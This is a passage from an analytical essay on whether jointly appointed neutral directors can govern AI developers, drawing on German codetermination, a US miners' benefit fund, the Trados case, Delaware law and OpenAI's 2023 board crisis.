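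Rare splits and timely decisions also don't show how often the eleventh member cast the deciding vote. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret. Broughman's model implies that the most effective director would leave a record of unanimous decisions, but a board whose two sides wanted similar things from the start would leave the same record.

The two sides in Germany did share an important aim. The labour representatives whom the commission interviewed wanted companies to stay profitable, because they wanted higher wages and secure jobs. Neumann disagreed with the commission's view that this was a common purpose. He argued that each side needed profit for its own separate goals, and that the two would still fight over how to use it. Even on his account, a company's failure would have hurt both sides.

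A mission body may not share that interest. It may want an AI developer to give up revenue to benefit people who neither work for the company nor own its shares. The German record is therefore encouraging for disputes over how to run a successful company, but much weaker evidence about disputes over whether to release a profitable product.

### Moving the decision to another board

Owners can also escape a neutral vote by moving decisions elsewhere. By 1953 new parent companies were appearing above the German coal and steel producers. The 1951 law had no provision for them, because the occupation powers had not allowed the trusts to reorganize. Some shareholders went to court to establish that a weaker 1952 law applied, which gave labour a third of the seats on the supervisory board and no representative on the managing board.

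The shareholders won. Spiro recounts that the unions had argued this outcome would defeat equal representation, because parent companies made the most important decisions. A supplementary law later gave parent companies boards with seven shareholder members, seven labour members and one neutral member.

A mission body could face the same problem even if it negotiated a perfect clause for a joint seat on the developer's board. If a parent company, a subsidiary or the executives can approve a model's release, the joint director's vote doesn't matter, so the clause has to cover that decision whoever makes it.

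### How labour got its own information

German labour members could also check what managers told them. Employees elected a works council every two years, and it usually sent its chairman and vice chairman to the supervisory board. The council's committees met regularly with managers about wages, accidents and other matters, so its members brought knowledge of the company to the board. The eleventh member could therefore hear a well-informed account from each side.

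Labour also had influence over one senior manager. The 1951 law requires the managing board to include a labour director with the same standing as the other managers. The supervisory board cannot appoint or dismiss this director against the votes of most of its labour members. Spiro found that these directors were responsible for personnel and social benefits, and that many had previously led works councils.

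An AI developer could adapt this rule for its head of safety. The board would need the support of most of the mission body's directors to hire or dismiss that executive. The head of safety could then tell the joint director about a failed test with much less fear of losing the job.

Germany's mineworkers' union suddenly had to find more than seventy labour managers in 1952, and some of them failed. Most of those in mining also met considerable opposition from fellow managers. Labour managers also came to see many questions as the company did. During wage negotiations in December 1955, all the labour managers in the steel companies reportedly supported the employers' rejection of the union's demands. A safety executive might similarly come to share the other executives' view of acceptable risk, even with a protected job.

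### The casting vote of 1976

The Biedenkopf commission advised against extending equal representation to the rest of the economy. It wanted labour to have more than a third of the seats but fewer than half, because it thought board members should cooperate to succeed rather than form two sides that neutralize each other. Neumann considered this inconsistent, since the commission's own research had found that boards with equal numbers worked well. He cited Heinz Hartmann's explanation that the commission wanted slightly more votes for the side more committed to profitability.

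The 1976 law came close to that result without a neutral member. It covers companies with more than 2,000 employees, though its text in juris excludes those under the coal and steel law. Shareholders and employees have equal numbers of seats. According to Eurofound's *Court sets stricter limits coal iron and steel co determination*, the shareholders' representatives elect the chair, who has two votes in a second ballot after a tie.

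On a board with ten members on each side, the shareholders can therefore win by eleven votes to ten. If each bloc votes as a unit, the shareholders' voting power index is one and labour's is zero. Labour members can still argue, obtain information and force a second ballot, but the shareholders don't need their agreement. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter had the chief executive break ties, which made it more like this law than the law of 1951.

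Employers still challenged the 1976 law, but the Constitutional Court rejected their case in 1979, according to Höpner (2007). Höpner regards the chair's double vote as a structural advantage for capital. He also describes how a second commission under Biedenkopf later attempted reform. The employers' representatives opposed its report, so only the three academic members signed it when they delivered it in December 2006. The academics could recommend a compromise but could not impose one, so the employers had little reason to accept it.

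Employers have also rejected the coal and steel law as a model for other industries. In *70 years of co-determination in the coal and steel industry*, the German employers' federation BDA argues that only the exceptional situation after the war can explain the law, including the threat that the Allies would dismantle the industry. The history largely supports this argument, though the federation has an obvious interest in making it. The owners accepted a neutral deciding vote when they were unusually weak, and German law gave the tie-breaking vote to the shareholders' side in most other large companies. A mission body may likewise find it easier to obtain a joint seat before a developer has investors who can insist on better terms for themselves.

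### The mine workers' fund

The American precedent was a benefit fund for miners and their families. Quimbee's *Blankenship v. Boyle*, a summary of a later lawsuit over the fund, explains that the United Mine Workers union and several coal operators created it by agreement, and that royalties from the operators paid for most of the benefits. The union and the employers each had one trustee, and a neutral trustee held the third vote.

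In 1948, the trustees of an earlier version of the fund deadlocked over pensions. The union's trustee was its president, John L. Lewis, and the employers' trustee was Ezra Van Horn. Miners across the country stopped work. Joseph Martin, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, suggested Styles Bridges, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, as the neutral trustee, and both sides accepted him. Bridges proposed a pension of $100 a month from the age of 62. Lewis voted for it and Van Horn against, so it passed two to one.

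Bridges had to choose during a strike that threatened the country's coal supply and could have lasted longer if the miners had rejected the plan. Pressure from outside the fund may have mattered as much as his own idea of a fair pension. His one vote with the union doesn't prove that he was biased.

Josephine Roche became the neutral trustee under a new agreement in 1950. She had run a union-friendly coal company in Colorado and was a longstanding ally of Lewis. She was also the fund's director, so as a trustee she was supposed to oversee her own management.

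Beneficiaries eventually sued. In *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971), heard in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., the defendants included Roche, the fund, the union, the National Bank of Washington and Tony Boyle, the union's president since 1963. Judge Gerhard Gesell found that Lewis had dominated the fund until his death in 1969 and that Roche had never disagreed with him.

The fund had used the National Bank of Washington from the beginning, and the union owned most of the bank's shares. The trustees had left tens of millions of dollars there in accounts that paid no interest. At 4 per cent interest, $50 million would earn $2 million a year for pensions and medical care. The bank could instead lend the money and keep the income, which benefited the union as its main shareholder.

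Gesell ordered Boyle and Roche to step down as trustees and the fund to stop using the bank. The bank asked for a delay while it appealed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Willie Ray Blankenship, National Bank of Washington v. W. A. (Tony) Boyle* (1971), accepted that the order would cause the bank irreparable injury, but refused the delay because the bank had not shown that its appeal was likely enough to succeed. The court also noted that Gesell had not relied on a general rule against trustees using a bank they operate, so the case depended on how these trustees had behaved.

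Roche's record is a reason not to rely on information alone. As the fund's director, she was better placed than almost any outside director to know where its money was. Loyalty to Lewis seems to explain her votes much better than ignorance does. Because she held both jobs, the employers' trustee also depended on staff who worked for her.

The employers had little reason to resist, because they owed the same royalty on each ton of coal whether or not the fund's cash earned interest. The beneficiaries bore the cost of the lost interest. A joint appointment protects people only if at least one appointing side is willing to defend their interests. The miners and their families had no trustee of their own, and the union meant to represent them profited from the arrangement.

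Roche leaned toward the union, whose longtime leader dominated the fund. This also went against the usual expectation that whoever holds a neutral seat will drift toward the owners. A mission body that had the closest relationship with a joint director could gain the same advantage over investors, and might then use it to protect its own position instead of the public.

### An umpire for a single dispute

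Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act, an American labour law of 1947, requires employers and employees to have equal representation in running a jointly managed benefit fund. The two sides may also agree to add neutral people. If they disagree and no neutral person has the power to break the deadlock, they must agree on an impartial umpire. If they fail to do so within a reasonable time, either side can ask a federal district court to appoint one.

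The umpire leaves after deciding a dispute, and so has less time to form the kind of loyalty Roche had to Lewis. Neither side can preserve a deadlock by keeping the position empty, because the other can go to court. But an umpire who arrives mid-dispute has to learn the facts quickly, often from the people involved in it.

The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the deciding person | What happens if the sides disagree on the person | Where the deciding person gets information |
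|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh member, 1951 law | The other ten members propose and the shareholders' meeting elects | Mediation and court review, then the shareholders choose alone | Managers, including a labour director, and members from both sides |
| Chair, 1976 law | The shareholders' representatives | The choice doesn't require labour's agreement | The managers and the shareholders' side |
| Neutral trustee, mine workers' fund | The union and the employers | In 1948 a politician suggested a name during a strike | Under Roche, the staff she managed |
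| Umpire, Taft-Hartley Act | The employers and employees | A federal court appoints someone | Mainly the two sides in the dispute |

An umpire could work well for some disputes at an AI developer, such as how much money to spend on safety research. A dispute over a model's release would be harder to settle this way, because a court might take weeks to appoint the umpire, who might then need weeks more to understand the technical evidence. Which side gained from the delay would again depend on whether the release needed the board's approval.

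### Strikes and elections

Workers had power that did not depend on the neutral seat. A strike threat helped German unions win the 1951 law, and a stoppage put pressure on both sides to accept Bridges in 1948. Owners who ignored the workers' representatives risked losing production. The public that a mission body represents can't stop work at an AI developer, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm may not know the board is discussing it.

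German workers could also replace many of their representatives. They elected the works councils, which held quarterly meetings where employees could criticize the councils' work. But nobody outside an AI developer elects the members of a body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If its directors stop defending the public, or agree to a joint director who won't, the public can't vote them out.

The beneficiaries of the miners' fund lacked an effective vote too, but they could sue the trustees. Delaware law doesn't give the same right to people affected by a public benefit corporation. A mission body in Lewis's position would therefore be less likely to be sued by the people it was meant to protect.

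The company's documents could give the mission body a partial substitute for a strike. If the documents barred a release unless the mission body's directors or the joint director consented, investors would lose revenue until they addressed the objection. But strikers lose wages, which gives them a reason to settle and owners some assurance that they won't strike over minor matters. A mission body with no financial stake loses no income by blocking a release, so investors are likely to resist giving it that power or to demand a short list of reasons for using it.

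## Whom must the deciding director serve in law?

A director of a Delaware company owes her duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever put her on the board. A jointly designated director therefore has no special duty to the two sides that agreed on her, and no duty to find a compromise between them. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, set out this rule in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a case about the sale of a startup.

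Directors who belong to a bloc have the same duty. A venture fund partner who sits on a startup's board also owes duties to the fund, but these don't reduce what she owes the startup. If the fund's interests differ from those of the startup's stockholders, she has a conflict of interest. Directors must use their own judgment about what will benefit stockholders over the long term, even if most stockholders want something else.

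### How the duty differs from arbitration

The company must honor preferred stockholders' special rights, such as the liquidation preference that pays them first in a sale, as it would a contract. But Laster concluded that when directors have a choice, they should generally put common stockholders first, because common stockholders own whatever remains after the company meets its other obligations.

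Broughman's unbiased director instead adds up what the founders and the investors would each receive. Laster quotes an example from Broughman and Jesse Fried that can show the difference. A startup's investors have a liquidation preference of $50 million, and within a year the company is equally likely to be worth $90 million or nothing. If it stays independent, the investors would receive $25 million on average and the common stockholders $20 million.

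Suppose a buyer offers $48 million today, all of which would go to the investors. The sale is worth $3 million more to the two sides combined than waiting, so Broughman's unbiased director would vote for it if the founders had no private benefits at stake. A director who put the common stockholders first would vote against it, because they would get nothing from the sale but an expected $20 million from waiting.

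Some scholars want the law to make directors maximize the combined value of the common and preferred stock. Laster objected that this would count the preferred stockholders' contractual rights but not those of creditors, employees or customers. He also thought directors would become less accountable if they had more interests to weigh. He rejected another theory that would let directors elected by the preferred stockholders favor them at the common stockholders' expense.

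A joint director who votes for a reasonable compromise is still unlikely to lose in court, because the standard judges apply is less strict than the duty itself. If most of the directors who made a decision were disinterested and independent, a court normally applies the business judgment rule and asks only whether the decision had a rational basis. In some situations, including many company sales, it asks whether the directors acted reasonably. If most of them had conflicts of interest, the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both process and price.

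The joint director can therefore matter in law even if her vote doesn't decide the outcome. On a 2-2-1 board where only the two investor directors have a conflict, she and the two founders make up a disinterested majority. If the buyer has also promised one founder a job important enough to affect his judgment, three of the five directors have conflicts, leaving no disinterested majority.

### The sale of Trados

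Trados made software for translators. It began raising venture capital in 2000, hoping to go public. Its revenue grew every year, but too slowly for its investors. In April 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive and began looking for a buyer. That summer it turned down a $40 million offer from a competitor, SDL, and hired Joseph Campbell as chief executive. Campbell returned the company to profit, and in 2005 the board sold it to SDL for $60 million, $50 million of it in cash and the rest in SDL stock.

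None of the seven directors held a seat that founders and investors had filled jointly. The table shows their connections and what they or their funds were due to receive from the sale.

| Director | Position or connection | Payment from the sale | Disinterested and independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Campbell | Chief executive | $2.34 million, plus a job and board seat at SDL | No |
| Jochen Hummel | Co-founder and technology chief | $1.09 million, plus a job at SDL | No |
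| Sameer Gandhi | Partner at the venture firm Sequoia | $4.4 million to Sequoia | No |
| David Scanlan | Wachovia's director, and a partner there until early 2005 | $8.1 million to Wachovia | No |
| Lisa Stone | Partner at the investment firm Hg | $18.9 million to Hg | No |
| Joseph Prang | Outside executive chosen by Sequoia | $220,633 through his investment company | No |
| Klaus-Dieter Laidig | Consultant chosen by the investment firm Invision | $4.3 million to Invision | The plaintiff did not dispute it |

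The preferred stockholders had a liquidation preference of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders. But the board had adopted a bonus plan that gave managers and other employees the first 13 per cent of the price, or $7.8 million. That left $52.2 million due to the preferred stockholders and nothing for the common stockholders. The preferred stockholders eventually received about $49.2 million, because most of the money held back for possible claims never reached them.

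The plan also changed what the two executives on the board had to gain. Without it, Hummel would have received about $0.5 million for his common stock and Campbell nothing for his options, so both would have had reason to hold out for a higher price or keep the company independent. Under the plan, the common stockholders would have received nothing unless the price exceeded $66.5 million, while the executives did well at $60 million. The investors had given the founder on the board a reason to side with them, so they didn't need a neutral director's vote.

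Marc Christen, who owned about 5 per cent of the common stock, sued. He argued that the directors should have kept the company independent so that the common stock could gain value.

Laster found that the executives had conflicts because the payments and jobs mattered to them personally. The three directors from the venture funds had conflicts because they also owed duties to funds that wanted to cash out. Gandhi had told his partners in 2003 that Trados would at best return their capital, and he wanted to spend his time on companies with more potential.

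### Why Prang did not count as independent

Prang neither worked for Trados nor managed a venture fund, so he looked more like an independent director. Laster cited research by Fried and Mira Ganor, who argued that such directors often side with venture investors because investors can recommend them for other boards. But Laster held that Christen couldn't rely on a general claim about Silicon Valley and had to prove that Prang himself lacked independence.

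Christen could do so because Prang's ties to Sequoia were unusually close. Sequoia had backed a company where Prang was president, and later asked him to work with it on others. Prang had invested about $300,000 in three Sequoia funds, one of which owned Trados preferred stock. He was also chief executive of another Sequoia-backed company, and Gandhi sat on its board. Laster concluded that these relationships gave Prang a sense of "owingness" toward Sequoia.

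Prang also stood to receive $220,633 for his preferred stock, almost twice his annual salary of $125,000. That was enough to make him interested in the sale even without his ties to Sequoia.

The finding about Prang's ties to Sequoia was less certain than the list suggests. Prang at first denied that Sequoia had chosen him for the board, and Laster wrote that he might well have decided differently if Prang had been more candid.

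Laidig was a part-time consultant to Invision and sat on the boards of two other companies it had backed. Christen didn't challenge his independence, so the judgment doesn't establish that such ties are harmless. Laidig said in his deposition that the board had never discussed the different interests of common and preferred stockholders, so a director can be treated as independent and still ignore the people he is supposed to protect.

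### Why the directors still won

With six of the seven directors conflicted, the defendants had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. Their case that the process was fair was weak. They had not set up an independent committee, asked the other common stockholders for separate approval, or obtained an outside opinion on whether the deal was fair. Laster also found much of their testimony unconvincing, including their claim that Trados was about to go bankrupt.

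The defendants won on the question of price. Their expert, Gregg Jarrell, estimated that Trados would have been worth $51.9 million if it had stayed independent and carried out Campbell's ambitious business plan. That was less than both the sale price and the preferred stockholders' claim of $57.9 million. The claim would also have kept growing, because the preferred stock earned an 8 per cent annual dividend. The venture funds had refused to invest more and had no obligation to do so.

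Laster found the opposing expert, William Becklean, much less persuasive. Becklean had first weighted his three valuation methods equally. When corrections lowered his results, he gave 60 per cent of the weight to the method with the highest value, which raised his estimate from $69.1 million to $75.6 million.

Laster concluded that Trados had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to yield any value for the common stockholders. Their stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so it was fair to pay them nothing. In the example with the $48 million offer, the common stock has an expected value of $20 million, so a conflicted board would have found it much harder to use the same defense.

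### Could stricter duties undermine a neutral director?

Broughman argued in 2010 that stronger legal duties could undermine the tie-breaking director, and his model suggests why. If the law makes her favor the common stockholders, investors can no longer expect her to weigh both sides equally. They may then insist on a board majority before they invest, and the founders would lose the protection she was meant to provide.

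Fear of litigation could have a similar effect. Christen first went to court in July 2005, and Laster did not decide the case until August 2013. Lawyers questioned Prang and other directors about their personal wealth. An outsider with little to gain from a board seat might refuse that risk, leaving the seat to people with closer ties to one side.

The main argument against Broughman is that the two sides on a board may agree at someone else's expense. His model assumes that the founders' director defends the founders' interests and that nobody else matters. At Trados, Hummel's bonus gave him reason to support the investors, and the loss fell on common stockholders outside the boardroom. They included Christen and Microsoft, and Microsoft abstained in the stockholder vote because it would receive nothing. A third director who only settled disputes between Hummel and the investors would have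 had little to do, but the duty gives her a reason to ask about people outside the boardroom.

The duty can also make a neutral director more valuable to both sides. Laster noted that he might have applied the business judgment rule if a properly advised committee of independent directors had approved the sale. The directors could then have avoided proving at trial that the deal was fair. Investors who expect to sell therefore have a reason to want at least some directors whose independence a court would accept.

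The business judgment rule weakens Broughman's concern, because under it courts rarely overrule directors who have no conflicts. Fiduciary duty probably affects how a joint director explains a compromise more than whether she votes for one.

### What changes at a public benefit corporation

In an ordinary corporation, directors can spend money on safety or delay a product if they believe this will benefit stockholders in the long run, for example by preventing lawsuits or a loss of customers. But Laster quotes another Delaware judge, Leo Strine, who holds that directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of serving stockholders.

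The balancing duty at a public benefit corporation lets directors treat those other interests as ends in themselves. Section 365 of the Delaware Code, which imposes the duty, does not specify how much weight each interest should receive. In the earlier example, a six-month delay would cost investors $50 million and spare the public $200 million in expected harm. The joint director could vote for the delay because the expected harm exceeds the cost to investors. She could also vote for release because the estimate of harm is uncertain and the company needs the revenue to continue its safety research.

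Whichever way the deciding director votes, her decision would normally pass the section's lenient test if she was informed and had no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give her a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Even if she balances the interests badly, she will usually owe no damages if she had no conflict and the charter protects directors as far as Delaware law allows.

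The director also owes no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the company's stated purpose. Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing only if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, listing would therefore lower the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. Many investors could meet the lower threshold, but a mission body that owned no shares could not.

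A stockholder who cares about the mission could buy $2 million of shares and sue over a later decision. But she would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have struck the same balance. The last of these is very hard to prove when the decision is whether to release a new technology and specialists disagree about its danger.

The duty therefore determines the outcome of very few of the disputes for which an AI developer would want a joint director. It rules out carelessness, self-dealing and extreme choices, but otherwise leaves the decision to her judgment.

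### Delaware's 2025 rules on independence

In March 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law, which deals with conflicts of interest. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defines a disinterested director as someone who is not a party to a transaction, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who has one. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

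The act also provides that if someone with an interest in the transaction nominates, designates or votes for a director, that "shall not, of itself, be evidence" that the director is biased. Under this rule, Sequoia's choice of Prang would not by itself have counted against him. But the rule doesn't exclude other evidence, and his business ties and his own payment would probably still disqualify him.

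At a listed company, if the board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, courts must presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she isn't a party. A stockholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Because the board makes this decision, a bloc with a board majority could help certify a joint director who favors it.

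The act limits what one neutral director can do on her own. If most of the directors have an interest in a deal, the board's approval protects it only if that approval comes from a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found disinterested. On a 2-2-1 board where the founders and investors all stand to gain personally from a sale, the joint director can't form that committee alone. The company would need a second neutral director, approval by disinterested stockholders or proof that the deal was fair.

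The act could also affect the mission body, because its definition of a controlling stockholder includes any person with the right to cause the election of a majority of directors "selected at the discretion of such person". On a literal reading, this could include a mission body that can fill four of seven seats alone, even if it has no financial stake. If the fourth seat requires someone else's consent, the mission body chooses only three directors at its own discretion and would probably fall outside that part of the definition. Courts may read the words differently, but a joint seat could reduce the mission body's legal exposure as well as its power.

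### How courts have treated the new rules

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the new protections did not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's powers, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that already existed. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous.

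Those questions concerned whether the legislature could make the changes, so the court did not have to decide how much weight a nomination should carry when a director has other ties to the person who nominated her. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* says it remains to be seen how courts will interpret the amendments. The words "of itself" leave room for a judge to consider the nomination along with the director's past work for an investor or her hope of another board seat.

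### Independent in law but not neutral

The new rules may have little effect on disputes about safety. Section 144 concerns transactions in which a director, officer or controlling stockholder has a separate interest. The release of an AI model usually isn't such a transaction. If a release raises the value of everyone's shares, the investors' directors receive no special benefit, so the law may treat them as disinterested even though they all want the release. An investor that also sells the developer computing power might have a separate interest, but most investors would not.

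The definitions also cover interests and relationships but not beliefs. A joint director who thinks nearly all warnings about AI are exaggerated can pass every test of independence, and so can one who would oppose almost any release, though neither is neutral between investors and a mission body. Conversely, a retired judge whom both blocs trust could fail the test for a particular sale because much of her savings is in the buyer's stock.

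A joint director who wants to check what the executives tell her can inspect more records than a stockholder can. The 2025 act usually limits stockholders to formal records, such as board minutes and materials that directors received. A director can also examine other corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper.

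She could use this right to ask for the five failed tests the executives left out of their presentation. But she would need to suspect that the tests existed, and she might have to sue the company while it prepared to release the model. A legally independent director who was inclined to trust the executives would probably never ask for them.

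## What did OpenAI's compromise directors do after November 2023?

OpenAI has never announced a jointly designated seat, but the outgoing board and Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed, ended the crisis of November 2023 by agreeing on three directors. Altman was a director again by March 2024. The new board later planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

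Much of the evidence about these events comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Former directors and executives testified at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and lawyers showed the jury private messages.

### The fourth vote against Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had a six-member board that oversaw a commercial subsidiary and chose its own new members. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the board dismissed Altman by four votes to none.

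| Director | Position | Vote on dismissal | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Did not vote | Returned as chief executive, but not yet as a director |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Did not vote | Returned as president, but not as a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | For | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director, chief executive of Quora | For | Stayed on the board |
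| Helen Toner | Independent director, AI policy researcher | For | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director, technology entrepreneur | For | Left the board |

Under Delaware's default rules, a six-member board needs four directors for a quorum, and four votes to act if everyone attends. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for their own removal, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote. If Altman and Brockman count as one bloc and the independent directors as another, Sutskever's Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of voting power, was only one sixth. But in this dispute, the independent directors could hope to add only his vote.

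*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's 2025 deposition, in which he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited because it became feasible only when several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and removing Altman would have taken five votes.

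Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The independent directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, according to the deposition. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

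Five days after the dismissal, Sutskever voted to bring Altman back. Hundreds of employees had said they would leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he feared the company would not survive. He had also signed a letter supporting Altman's return, according to Fortune (2026). He said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The independent directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, so only four directors remained, and the three independents could have outvoted him. They gave way because of events outside the boardroom.

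Sutskever held the swing vote but was not neutral. He worked under Altman, whom he wanted to dismiss, and owned part of the company. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he estimated at the trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion. In the deposition, however, he denied that he had worried about losing his equity that weekend.

### What the directors said they had not been told

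McCauley believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on management to keep the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

Toner said she learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, Robertson and colleagues report. She also said she discovered that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models before release. She testified that Altman did not give the directors candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026).

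Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who left in 2023, also testified that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and that all its members were extremely concerned. Zilis has worked for Musk and has four children with him, so her testimony calls for some caution. But Toner had no such tie, and their accounts agree on this point.

Zilis was also concerned about a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both disclosed their interests and did not vote, but the other directors still had to judge a deal from which OpenAI's leaders stood to gain. Zilis thought it was a large bet on unproven technology and unlike anything else the board had considered.

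Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said there had been misunderstandings, described himself as honest, and criticized how the directors had handled his removal. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said he believed so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

OpenAI's lawyers challenged the evidence against Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her account with several people it described, and said he had not thought to do so. The memo suggested that the directors speak to other named employees, but he did not know whether they did.

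Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023, came out without a Deployment Safety Board review and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo also covered the episode, but under questioning he said he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had learned that firsthand knowledge is important and that secondhand claims should lead to further investigation.

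The directors had therefore moved from relying on one executive to relying heavily on another. Murati had serious complaints about Altman, testifying that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she wanted him back after his dismissal and thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

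There is good evidence that the board learned of ChatGPT only after its release. Without the records of the GPT-4 Turbo review, it is harder to tell whether Altman misled the directors about it. The directors had wide discretion to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted, but a short independent inquiry would have given them a much stronger case to put to employees.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI has a separate appeal there in a trade secrets case.

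### The bargain over three names

Only the four remaining directors could formally choose their successors. Altman and Microsoft had no vote, but the directors needed a board that Altman would accept, because the employees might follow him if he left for good.

Microsoft had made that threat credible by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. If most employees had accepted, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few staff, while those who left continued their work at Microsoft, which it did not control. Directors who wanted to protect the mission therefore had a bad fallback if the talks failed.

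Sutskever said in his deposition that the directors also briefly considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He didn't know which company had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended soon after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A director who believed that would have been harder to pressure, but Sutskever did not believe it at the time.

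A court exhibit preserves part of the bargaining in text messages from 21 November 2023 between Altman and three Microsoft executives: Satya Nadella (chief executive), Brad Smith (president) and Kevin Scott (chief technology officer). An earlier public copy had the candidates' names redacted. GeekWire describes the unredacted version, and the table gives some of the names.

| Candidate | What the messages show | What happened |
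|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, co-founder of the software company Sierra | Altman proposed him | Joined and became chair |
| Larry Summers, former U.S. Treasury secretary | Altman proposed him and Smith thought him too risky | Joined, then resigned in November 2025 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Altman proposed that he stay | Stayed |
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott and Nadella opposed her | Did not join |
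| Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director | Scott suggested him and Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott praised her and Nadella approved | Did not join |

By that evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself returning as chief executive but without a board seat. Smith called Summers smart but "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept Summers given where the talks stood, but made clear that he disliked the arrangement. He asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it. Nadella asked to call Summers that night.

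Altman's reply reads like a concession, which suggests that the outgoing directors wanted Summers or at least preferred him to other candidates. But the messages cover only one side of the negotiation, so they can't show who first suggested him. D'Angelo's place is easier to explain, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and so gave the outgoing directors one colleague on the new board who knew their reasons. Taylor and Summers could still outvote him two to one.

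Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed Microsoft's influence over a board on which it had no formal role. One of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff, called Nadella instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of a new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. According to GeekWire, he testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. He said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

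Microsoft had a $13 billion investment to protect, and a memo Smith sent to its board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion. Nadella also feared a mass departure of employees, which he thought would hurt both companies, according to The American Bazaar.

In the exhibit, Altman proposed all three of the first directors, and Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection, so it doesn't support the claim that Microsoft picked them. But Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept the board, and they ruled out candidates to protect Microsoft's commercial position. Microsoft's job offer probably had more effect than any of the messages, because it weakened the outgoing directors no matter which candidates were under discussion.

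None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a safety background. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he didn't think safety was the problem, and the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Two sides can therefore agree on capable directors who lack the expertise the mission requires.

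### The review and Altman's return to the board

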